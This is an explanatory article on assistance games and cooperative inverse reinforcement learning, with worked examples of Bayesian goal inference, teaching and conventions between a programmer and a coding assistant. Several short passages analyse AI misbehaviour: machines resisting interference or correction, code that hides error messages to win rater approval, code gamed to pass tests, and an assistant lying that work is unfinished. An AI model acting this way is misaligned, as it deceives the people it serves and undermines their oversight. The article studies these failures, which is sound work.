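# Assistance games: how a human and an AI that does not know the human's goal can act as a team

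## Background: learning what a person wants from what they do

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system, called the assistant, that work towards the same goal when only the person knows the goal at the start. The assistant does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has a reason to find out what that is, and the person has a reason to help. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in a paper titled *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They meant it as a contribution to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. The model builds on the standard mathematics of decisions that unfold over time, and on methods for working out people's goals from their behaviour.

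### A fixed goal, wrongly stated

AI researchers have mostly designed machines by writing down an objective and leaving the machine to pursue it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the inventors of CIRL, calls this the "standard model" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. It works well for chess, where the rules define winning. Outside such artificial settings, he argues, people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly.

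The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry as early as 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he finds out that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener was partly concerned that a machine may act so fast, and so irrevocably, that nobody has the information to step in before it has finished. In that case, he wrote, people need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

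Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add two more cases. In the first, King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that. The second, from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, is a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer rewards it each time it cleans up some dirt. A robot that is working properly would earn the most reward by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again, for as long as the battery lasts.

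Economists study a similar difficulty as the principal–agent problem, in which an employer tries to set incentives for an employee who has interests of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine has no such interests, so the difficulty comes entirely from missing information. If designers could write down the correct reward, they could program it in. This assumes that a machine will pursue whatever reward its designers give it, and ensuring that is a separate, hard problem. Russell adds that a wrong objective does more harm when the machine is more capable. A sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to acquire resources and guard against interference, because both make it more likely to achieve that objective.

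### Decisions that unfold over time

The vacuum cleaner also serves to introduce the usual way of writing such problems down, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has five parts:

- **States** are the ways things can stand. Here the floor is either dirty or clean.
- **Actions** are what the machine can do: clean, dump its dirt, or wait.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier makes a difference.
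- The **reward function** attaches a number to each action in each state.
- The **discount factor**, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so a machine does slightly better by hurrying. With γ = 0 it would ignore everything except the immediate reward.

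The arithmetic shows how the vacuum cleaner goes wrong. Let γ be 0.9, let the floor start dirty, and suppose that every action works. If the robot earns 1 for each act of cleaning, then cleaning once and waiting earns 1 in total, while cleaning and dumping in turn earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. Now suppose the designer pays 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor. Cleaning once and waiting then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, and the dumping loop still earns only 5.3. A small change in the wording of the reward has reversed the ranking of the two policies. (The second reward has gaps as well. It would favour a robot that locks the family out of the room.)

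When designers know the transition probabilities and there are few states, they can calculate the optimal policy directly. Otherwise they use reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries actions, observes the rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward.

### Acting on a belief

In an MDP the machine sees the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it receives only observations that give it information about the state, and it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over what it cannot see. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis were true.

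Suppose that a household assistant finds loose papers on the floor. They are either rubbish or notes that the owner wants to keep, and the assistant starts at 50% for each. The owner then walks in and steps carefully around them. Say she would do this 80% of the time if they were notes and 30% of the time if they were rubbish. The probability that they are notes becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

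Suppose that binning rubbish is worth 1, binning notes is worth −10, and leaving the papers alone is worth 0. Binning the papers now has an expected value of about −7, so leaving them is better. Now suppose the assistant can also ask the owner, who answers truthfully, but interrupting her subtracts 0.1. With probability 0.27 she says the papers are rubbish, and the assistant gains 1 by binning them. Otherwise it leaves them alone. Asking is therefore worth about 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.17, more than either alternative. The assistant gets no reward for asking itself, so this value comes from the better decision that her answer allows.

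The example also shows that uncertainty about a goal changes behaviour only while there is more to learn about the goal. Russell notes that if no more evidence can arrive, a machine may as well average over the possible objectives and treat the average as fixed. An assistant that could not ask or watch would do this and leave the papers on the floor.

A belief contains everything from the past that the machine needs to choose its best action, so a POMDP amounts to an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two hypotheses, and Murphy describes calculating the best action exactly as wildly intractable in general.

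### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The 80% and 30% in the example were given, but a real assistant needs a theory of how a person's wants lead to their actions. One source of such a theory is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Reinforcement learning does the reverse, finding behaviour that earns a given reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell intended IRL for modelling how people and animals learn and for supplying a reward function for an artificial agent.

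Ng and Russell argued for recovering the reward rather than copying the behaviour because a reward is often a much more compact description. A reward can also carry over to new situations. A memorised route around the coffee table stops working when the furniture moves, but a robot that has learned "reach the door without hitting anything" can plan a new one. Engineers have used IRL in this way for self-driving cars, which must handle roads that no demonstration covered.

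The main technical obstacle is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell chose a reward under which the observed policy is better than its alternatives by as much as possible. Later researchers used Bayesian methods to maintain a probability distribution over the candidate rewards and update it with each observation. Neither approach removes the ambiguity, but the Bayesian one represents how uncertain the assistant is about the reward, which the assistant needs to know to judge when a question is worth asking.

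With IRL, a simple plan for alignment is to let the machine watch people, infer their reward function and then act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan.

A machine can infer from a person's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee. If it adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, when the person wanted it to bring them a cup. The inference is correct, but the designer has misused the result. The designer can easily fix this by giving the machine one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward. The machine gets better at this as it learns what that reward is.

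The second flaw is more fundamental. IRL assumes an expert demonstration, in which the person acts to earn the most reward, as if no assistant were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches very little about making coffee. The assistant never learns where the spare coffee is, or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate. A person who wanted the assistant to learn would explain the steps and open the cupboard to show what is inside. The assistant might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or make a few bad cups under supervision.

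Standard IRL does not account for any of this, and teaching can even cause it to infer the wrong goal. If the person goes out of her way to open the cupboard, an assistant that assumes all her actions are efficient must conclude that she values opening cupboards. To interpret the detour correctly, the assistant must consider that she may have made it to teach. Her best way of teaching and the assistant's best way of learning then depend on each other, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person and the assistant as players in a game.

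### People who choose well, but not always

IRL in its strict form has a further weakness: people make mistakes. If an assistant takes every choice to be the best one available, a single slip rules out the person's true reward for good. Most work on learning rewards therefore uses a softer assumption, that people are noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". They choose better options more often, but not always. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, the probability of choosing an option a is

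P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / sum of exp(β × value of b) over all available options b.

The number β (beta) sets how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come close to always choosing the best option.

Suppose coffee is worth 2 to a person and tea is worth 1. With β = 1, she chooses coffee with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability rises to about 95%. Only the difference in value matters, so drinks worth 12 and 11 would give the same percentages. She often picks the worse option when the two are close in value, and her errors become very rare as the gap grows.

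An assistant can run the formula backwards to infer her preference from her choices. Suppose it knows that she prefers one drink to the other by 1, but has no idea which. With β = 1, seeing her choose coffee once raises its belief that she prefers coffee from 50% to 73%. A second coffee raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. Had the assistant assumed β = 3, it would have reached 95% after the first cup. That is too fast if her true β is 1, because she then picks the drink she likes less on about 27% of mornings. If the first morning is one of these, the assistant becomes 95% sure of the wrong preference.

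β is also hard to measure. Doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot show whether someone has weak preferences or makes many mistakes. Researchers who want to estimate it need some case in which they already know the reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains.

Jeon and colleagues show that the formula covers far more than explicit answers to questions. A person who pushes a robot arm aside has chosen that correction over others she could have made. Shoes lined up by the front door are also evidence, since somebody chose to put them that way. The formula's weakness is that it treats all error as random. Someone who always takes whichever jar is at the front of the shelf is making a systematic mistake, but an assistant that uses the formula will conclude that she likes what is in the jar. *Beyond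 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of human limitations on similar grounds. The noisily rational human was still the standard model in 2026, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying β with the likely reliability of each piece of feedback.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training the large language models behind chatbots, uses the same formula. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices under the two-option case of the formula, usually with β set to 1. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-scoring answers, typically with a penalty for straying too far from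 the original model. In the basic method, learning the reward from human choices is a separate stage, and developers then train the language model as if the finished reward model's scores were correct. Murphy contrasts this with an assistance game, where the reward remains unknown and the assistant keeps learning about it while acting.

Russell stated the alternative to the standard model as three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

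## Setting up the game

An assistance game gives these principles a mathematical form. It adds to a Markov decision process a second player and a reward parameter, θ (theta), which determines the reward and which only one of the players can see.

### The parts and the order of play

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant for a function that removes duplicates from a list, but doesn't say whether the remaining entries should keep their original order or be sorted. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that θ in a coding task could be the set of tests the code should pass. In this example, θ could be either of two sets of tests. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, one set requires the output 3, 1, 2 and the other requires 1, 2, 3.

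Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by eight parts, which the coding task fills in as follows.

| Part | Meaning | In the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world, which both players see | the code file and the chat so far |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | send a message, edit the code, accept it |
| Aᴬ | the assistant's actions | write code, ask a question, wait |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | an edit changes the file exactly as typed |
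| Θ | the possible values of θ | the two sets of tests |
| R | the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 10 for finished code that passes the tests in θ, minus the cost of the programmer's time |
| P₀ | the prior, a probability for each starting state and value of θ | an empty file; 60% original order, 40% sorted |
| γ | the discount factor | 1, because the task is short |

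The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state s and choose their actions, aᴴ and aᴬ, at the same time. Both then receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) and see each other's action, and the world moves to its next state with the probabilities in T.

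The reward measures how well the assistant has done, but the assistant does not see it. If it saw the reward at each step, it could often work out θ and would hardly need the human. In the formal definition, the assistant's policy therefore depends only on the past states and actions, while the human's policy also depends on θ.

The optimal policy pair is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Designers do not have to add a separate reward for teaching or learning, because both already raise the shared reward.

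In the coding task, suppose for now that programmers with either goal would word the request in the same way, so that it leaves the assistant's belief at 60% for the original order. Answering a question costs the programmer 1, and repairing code that gets the order wrong costs her 4. If the assistant writes the order-keeping version at once, the expected reward is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 8.4.

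If the AI asks first, it is certain to write the right version, and the reward is 10 − 1 = 9. Asking is better than guessing here, and stays better as long as the chance of getting the order wrong is above 25%, because a repair lowers the reward four times as much as an answer does.

The programmer has a choice too. She could include one example of the output in her request, which would subtract 0.5 from the reward but make both the question and the repair unnecessary, bringing the reward to 9.5. The example only helps if the assistant uses it, so her best policy depends on the assistant's.

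### Choices for the modeller

Almost anything that determines the reward can serve as θ. An earlier model, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), uses a finite set of goals, such as the dishes someone might want to cook. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is a single number between 0 and 1 that weighs paperclips against staples. Laidlaw and colleagues study an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, and their θ is a complete block-by-block plan of the house. It has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), θ assigns a separate reward to every state. A short list of goals keeps the calculations manageable but limits what the assistant can discover. With only two sets of tests in Θ,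 the coding assistant could never find out that the programmer wanted the entries in reverse order.

The same is true of a goal that is in Θ but has a prior probability of zero, because under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise that probability. This is a reason to use a wide prior. With a wide prior, though, the assistant needs more evidence before it can act with confidence. If the prior had put 95% on the original order, the coding assistant would have written the code at once, for an expected reward of 9.8.

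Modellers can ease this conflict with a prior that covers many goals but favours plausible ones. Laidlaw and colleagues draw their goals from a dataset of Minecraft houses. Because houses have a regular structure, the assistant can infer a good deal about the rest of a house from a few of the human's actions. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Rohin Shah proposes basing the prior on how people have already arranged the world. On the TalkRL podcast, he gave the example of a vase on a table, which is easy to knock over and very hard to put back together. If it is still intact, somebody probably wants it that way. A prior based only on such evidence would strongly favour leaving everything as it is, so Shah combines it with evidence from later interaction.

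The modeller must also decide who moves when. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let both players move at once, while Fern and colleagues have them take turns, with "do nothing" as one of the options. Turns suit a chat, in which the assistant responds to what the programmer has just written, as well as the desktop assistants and smart homes that Fern and colleagues had in mind. Simultaneous moves suit two players who edit the same file. They are also more general, because a modeller can reproduce turn-taking by ignoring one player's action at each step.

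The game must also specify whether θ can change. If θ is fixed, evidence accumulates, so what the programmer reveals in the morning still helps the assistant in the afternoon. But if she changes her mind over lunch, an assistant that assumes a fixed θ will misread her new behaviour as evidence about a goal she has had all along. Fern and colleagues keep the goal fixed within an episode and draw a new one for the next, which fits a person who looks for a different folder each time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) has the two players meet over many rounds, and what only the human can see may change between rounds.

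All these versions assume that the human knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In this version, the human chooses repeatedly among options and is still learning how much she likes each one while the assistant tries to help. Her early choices are therefore a poor guide to her preferences, even if she makes no mistakes.

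### The human as environment or as player

Fern and colleagues call their model a hidden-goal MDP. It includes the human's policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions in each state under each goal. The policy need not be optimal. It has no memory, so her actions depend only on the current state and her goal. Because this policy is given, the human is part of the environment, and only the assistant has decisions to make.

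This approach can accommodate anyone whose habits we can measure or estimate. Fern and colleagues tested it on people in two game-like computer environments, and on folder navigation, where the assistant predicted which folder a user wanted and offered shortcuts. The approach substantially reduced users' effort in all three settings.

They also analysed a simpler model in which the assistant offers one piece of help at each step. The user accepts any offer that suits her goal and loses nothing from a useless one. Under these conditions, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. On average, it misses no more chances to help than there are bits of uncertainty in the prior, which is about 10 for 1,000 equally likely folders. These conditions are demanding, and the coding task doesn't meet them because the programmer has to repair code with the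 wrong order.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of their own model, but in their game the human is a player who chooses her policy to earn the shared reward. In a hidden-goal MDP, the programmer's policy is given, so she includes an example in her request only if that policy already has her do so. She wouldn't start including examples even if a new assistant made better use of them. In the game, she has a reason to teach the assistant by including an example, because doing so raises the reward from 9 to 9.5.

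The drawback is a stronger assumption about people. Designers using the older model need an accurate description of what the programmer does, whereas those who rely on the newer model's optimal policy pair need her to do what would be best, which she may not have worked out.

In the principal–agent problem, the two players also have different information, but their interests differ. A freelance programmer who charges by the hour gains from a vague request, because it takes longer to satisfy. If the client instead pays for code that passes tests, the freelancer may write code that does little else. Economists therefore look for contracts that bring the agent's interests closer to the principal's.

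The players in an assistance game need no contract, because both receive the same reward. The assistant gains nothing from a vague request, and the programmer has no reason to exaggerate how much she cares about the order of the list. Each can take the other's signals as an attempt to help. This depends on there being only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of humans with competing objectives as a possible extension, and members of such a group could have reasons to misstate what they want.

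### Helping while still learning

A simple plan is to infer people's reward function first and then act on it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes what an assistant gains by doing both together.

They begin by fixing the human's policy, as Fern and colleagues do. The game then becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. The human's behaviour becomes part of the way the world changes. In state s she takes action aᴴ with probability πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), where πᴴ is her policy. Because this probability depends on θ, her action is evidence about θ, and Bayes' rule gives

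new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The transition probabilities T drop out, as they are the same for every θ. Everything the assistant learns about the goal therefore comes through its model of the human.

In the coding task, suppose now that programmers who want a sorted list mention sorting in 70% of their requests, and that the others never do. The request in question does not mention it. The assistant's belief that she wants a sorted list falls from 40% to

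(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 17%.

This is below the 25% threshold at which a question is worth asking, so the assistant should write the order-keeping version without asking. If programmers who want a sorted list mention it only 20% of the time, the assistant's belief that the programmer wants one falls only to 35%, and it should still ask. The right response to the same request therefore depends on the human's policy, πᴴ.

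Reward learning is a restricted case of this POMDP with two phases. In the first phase, the assistant can question or observe the human but cannot yet do anything useful. In the second, it acts but can learn nothing more about θ, so it maximises expected reward under the belief it formed in the first. Shah argues that this restriction rules out sensible behaviour, and he illustrated the point on TalkRL with household examples.

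Alice has asked her assistant to bake a pie and has left for the office, where it cannot reach her. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the assistant can make the crust, ask about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A two-phase learner cannot form this plan, because it must finish asking questions before it starts baking. It has to either wait until she returns to start baking or guess the filling.

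Turner and colleagues work out a general version of this situation, in which the assistant learns θ in full at some later, random time. Let p be the chance of this at each step. Until it happens, the assistant should act as if the reward for being in state s were

(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average value of s once θ is known,

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages are over the prior, and "value" means the total discounted reward that the assistant could earn from s onwards. The second term rewards the assistant for keeping its options open, as it does when it makes a crust that suits any filling. When p is close to 0, almost nothing but the average reward counts.

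The formula assumes that p is the same whatever the assistant does. Turner and colleagues warn that keeping options open may be a bad objective for an assistant that shares an environment with people, because an assistant with that objective may prevent them from correcting it.

In Shah's next example, a household assistant that sets out to learn Alice's whole reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. The answers are all evidence about θ. But an assistant that plans and learns at the same time can predict that the last answer will probably never affect what it does, so it can put off that question until a landing looks likely.

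The assistant can also learn without asking anything. It starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is safe under almost any θ. Meanwhile it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A two-phase learner could help only with the next pie, after watching her make the whole of this one. Shah argues that alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting does not solve the problem either, because the part that learns and the part that acts still do not take each other's plans into account.

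These comparisons are between ideal assistants. Shah acknowledges that he examines whether optimal behaviour in the game is what people want, and leaves aside how to compute it, which is hard for POMDPs in general. He also distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does. Developers could use human feedback to train an assistant that makes the crust first and asks about the filling later. The examples therefore count against systems that behave like the two-phase learner, however they were trained.

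### Rewarding success instead of approval

Laidlaw and colleagues argue more directly against RLHF as a training method, because an answer that fools the human raters gets as much reward as a correct one. They add that RLHF discourages clarifying questions, because it trains the model to get a high rating on each single response.

Suppose the coding assistant can handle a difficult request in two ways. If it writes straightforward code, the code passes the programmer's tests 70% of the time. An error message appears whenever the code fails, so she also approves it 70% of the time. If the assistant writes code that suppresses error messages, the code passes only 60% of the time but looks right 95% of the time. Training on approval favours the second method, by 95 to 70. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the code passes the tests, so the first method is better, by 70 to 60.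 The assistant still uses the programmer's approval as evidence about θ, but gets no reward for the approval itself.

For this to work, the training software must be able to compute the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues make this possible by training their assistant with a simulated human. The software picks a house from the dataset, shows the plan to the simulated human but not to the assistant, and scores every block either one places or breaks against the plan. Nobody has a plan like this for what a real programmer wants. What the assistant learns in simulation will carry over to real people only if the simulated humans behave enough like them and have similar goals. Laidlaw and colleagues call an accurate human model essential.

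The human model πᴴ has to allow for people being fooled. If πᴴ implies that programmers approve code only when it works, the assistant will treat approval as proof that the code works, even when the code only looks right.

θ also has to capture everything that matters to the programmer. If it is just a set of tests, then code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs earns the full reward, even if it fails on every other list. The tests would then be an imperfect substitute for what she wants, as the rater's approval is in RLHF.

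Even with the right θ and an accurate human model, the assistant may have other reasons to mislead. For example, a programmer might often "correct" code that was already right. The assistant could increase the shared reward by telling her that the function is unfinished until it is too late for her to change it. The shared reward penalizes this deception only if θ gives weight to her knowing the truth and making her own decisions.

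## How each player's best strategy depends on the other's

In the coding task, the programmer should include an example of the output only if the assistant will use it. But the assistant can also learn from a request that has no example. Suppose programmers who want a sorted list always include an example, while those who want the original order never do. A missing example then means "original order", and the assistant can write the code at once. The 60% who want the original order earn the full 10 and the other 40% earn 9.5, so the expected reward is 9.8. This beats the 9.5 that the players earn when every programmer includes an example.

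The gain depends on how the assistant interprets a missing example. If it assumes that a missing example carries no information about the order, it will ask a question, which lowers the programmer's payoff by 1. She would then do better to include an example, whichever order she wants, because that lowers her payoff by only 0.5. Once every programmer includes an example, a missing one does carry no information about the order, so the assistant's assumption is correct.

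To interpret a single action, the assistant needs to know the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Her best policy also depends on how the assistant will interpret her. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) points out that this can go on forever, because she needs a belief about the assistant's belief, the assistant needs a belief about that belief, and so on.

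Researchers call an assistant literal if it assumes, as standard IRL does, that the human is giving an expert demonstration. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to teach the assistant. A pragmatic assistant expects this and interprets her actions accordingly, much as a listener works out what a speaker means partly from what she could have said but didn't.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game small enough to solve by hand. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant sees what she made, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

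In expert demonstration, two staples earn the human 2(1 − θ), one of each earns 1, and two paperclips earn 2θ. If she ignores the assistant, she makes two staples when θ is below ½, two paperclips when it is above ½, and one of each only when it is exactly ½.

The assistant's best response to this policy depends only on the average θ under its belief, because the reward is linear in θ. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. Making 90 staples is then its best choice, with an expected value of 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each and 22.5 for making 90 paperclips. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

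With the assistant's policy fixed in this way, each of the human's actions brings a different total.

| The human makes | The assistant then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is best when its total, 51, exceeds the other two totals, which happens when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for example, an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the assistant makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1 and the assistant's are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

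The assistant has no reason to change its policy in response. If the human makes two staples, θ now lies between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still best. If the human makes one of each, the average is still ½. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this pair as the optimal one for this game.

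The game also shows that what the same action implies about θ depends on the human's policy. Two staples imply an average θ of 0.25 if an expert made them, 0.22 if the human who teaches made them, and 0.17 if they came from a human who makes one of each whenever θ is between ⅓ and ⅔.

Over all values of θ, teaching raises the expected reward only from 69 to about 69.27. It changes what the human does for 11% of the values, and raises the reward for those by 2.5 on average. The total gain is close to the maximum, because the expected reward would be about 69.28 if the assistant knew θ from the start.

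Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove a theorem: there are assistance games in which expert demonstration is not the human's best response to an assistant that expects it. In such games, an assistant that uses IRL in the usual way gives the human a reason to violate the assumption on which it relies. The theorem says only that such games exist, and in this one the violation is worth very little on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. (Whether people really do so is a question for experiments with people.)

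### Teaching a route

To see how much teaching helps in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that moves around a grid. The value of each square is a weighted sum of features, and each feature measures how close the square is to some point on the grid. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows the weights, θ. For the first half of the game, the human steers the robot while the assistant watches. The assistant then starts from a random square and acts alone.

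The assistant infers the weights by maximum-entropy IRL, a method that treats the human as noisily rational in her choice of a whole route. In effect, it looks for weights that would lead such a person to collect about as much of each feature as her route did. The simulated teacher exploits this by choosing the route that maximises

reward of the route − η × (distance between the route's features and the target features)².

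The target features are the average features the assistant would expect from someone with the true weights. The number η (eta) sets how much reward the human will give up to come close to them. The formula only approximates her best response, because computing the exact one would take too long.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the assistant learns where the highest reward is but little else. The teacher visits both areas, so the assistant's estimate of the rewards across the map is much more accurate.

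They compared the two kinds of human on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with 3 features and again with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the assistant loses by acting on the weights it inferred rather than on the true ones. They also measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how much the routes produced by each differed. Teaching did better on all three measures, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. On the two secondary measures, the advantage was greater with 3 features, presumably because there was less to teach.

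The simulated teacher's formula includes the assistant's learning method, which gives her an advantage that most people would lack. The experiment therefore measures how much teaching helps when the teacher knows how the assistant learns.

In a follow-up, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β, which here is how rational the assistant assumes the teacher to be. The teacher did best when β was moderate. With β at 0, the assistant assumes she moves at random, so it learns nothing from her route. With a very high β, it expects to see only the best route. Many different weights have the same best route, so she can't show the assistant which of them is right. With a moderate β, the assistant also considers good but imperfect routes, so a visit to a second area suggests that this area is valuable too.

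### When both players adapt

In the grid experiment the human adapts to the assistant, but the assistant still interprets her route as if she were not teaching. Fisac and colleagues let both players adapt. Their human is noisily rational, and she takes into account how each action will change what the assistant believes:

P(action | θ, belief) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, belief; θ)).

Here Q is the total reward the team can expect if she takes the action, given the assistant's current belief. The assistant uses the same probabilities to update that belief by Bayes' rule.

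These definitions are circular. Q depends on what the assistant will do next, which depends on its new belief. That belief depends on P, and P depends on Q. A solution, called a fixed point, is a set of mutually consistent values for all three. Finding one replaces working through the endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

In the model, the human can work out what the assistant currently believes, and her mistakes about this count as part of the noise in her choices.

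Fisac and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. In one example, the human wants soup, but the assistant at first believes she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human does nothing. A pragmatic assistant infers that she wants soup, because she would have used that turn to add spinach if she wanted salad. A literal assistant sees the same actions but never works this out, because it assumes she acts as if the assistant already knew the recipe.

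With four possible recipes and no initial hint, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant made the right dish 97% of the time when her β was 5, while an expert human and a literal assistant did so 46% of the time. The advantage depended heavily on how reliable the human was. With β at 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, compared with 25% for random guessing. With a perfectly rational human, they were 100% and 71%. The players in each pair had correct models of each other, so these results do not show how well a pragmatic assistant would do with a person who isn't teaching.

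### More than one code

A fixed point or an equilibrium guarantees only that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium, since any change that helped one player would raise the shared reward, which is already at its maximum. But there can be other equilibria with lower reward.

The coding task has at least three equilibria. In the best of them, only programmers who want a sorted list include an example, and the expected reward is 9.8. In the second, only those who want the original order include an example, and the assistant takes a missing one to mean "sorted". This earns slightly less, 9.7, because more programmers have to write an example. In the third, every programmer includes an example, and the assistant would ask a question if one were missing. This earns 9.5, and neither player can improve on it alone. A programmer who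 left out her example would have to answer a question, and an assistant that changed its response to a missing example would gain nothing, because no example is ever missing.

Either of the first two codes works well if both players use it, but the players do worse if they use different codes, as these expected rewards show.

| | Assistant takes "no example" to mean original order | Assistant takes "no example" to mean sorted |
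|---|---|---|
| Only programmers who want a sorted list give an example | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Only programmers who want the original order give an example | 8.1 | 9.7 |

When the codes clash, the players earn less than the 8.4 they would get if the assistant ignored the request's wording and guessed. A clash could happen if the programmer had picked up her habits from a different assistant. If both players notice the problem and switch codes at the same moment, their codes clash again.

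In the coding task, one code is at least slightly better than the other. Fisac and colleagues describe a case where two conventions earn the same reward. A human can press a blue or a red button to make a robot fetch a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for red works just as well as pressing blue for blue if both players expect it, but blue for blue seems more natural. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to take this tendency into account.

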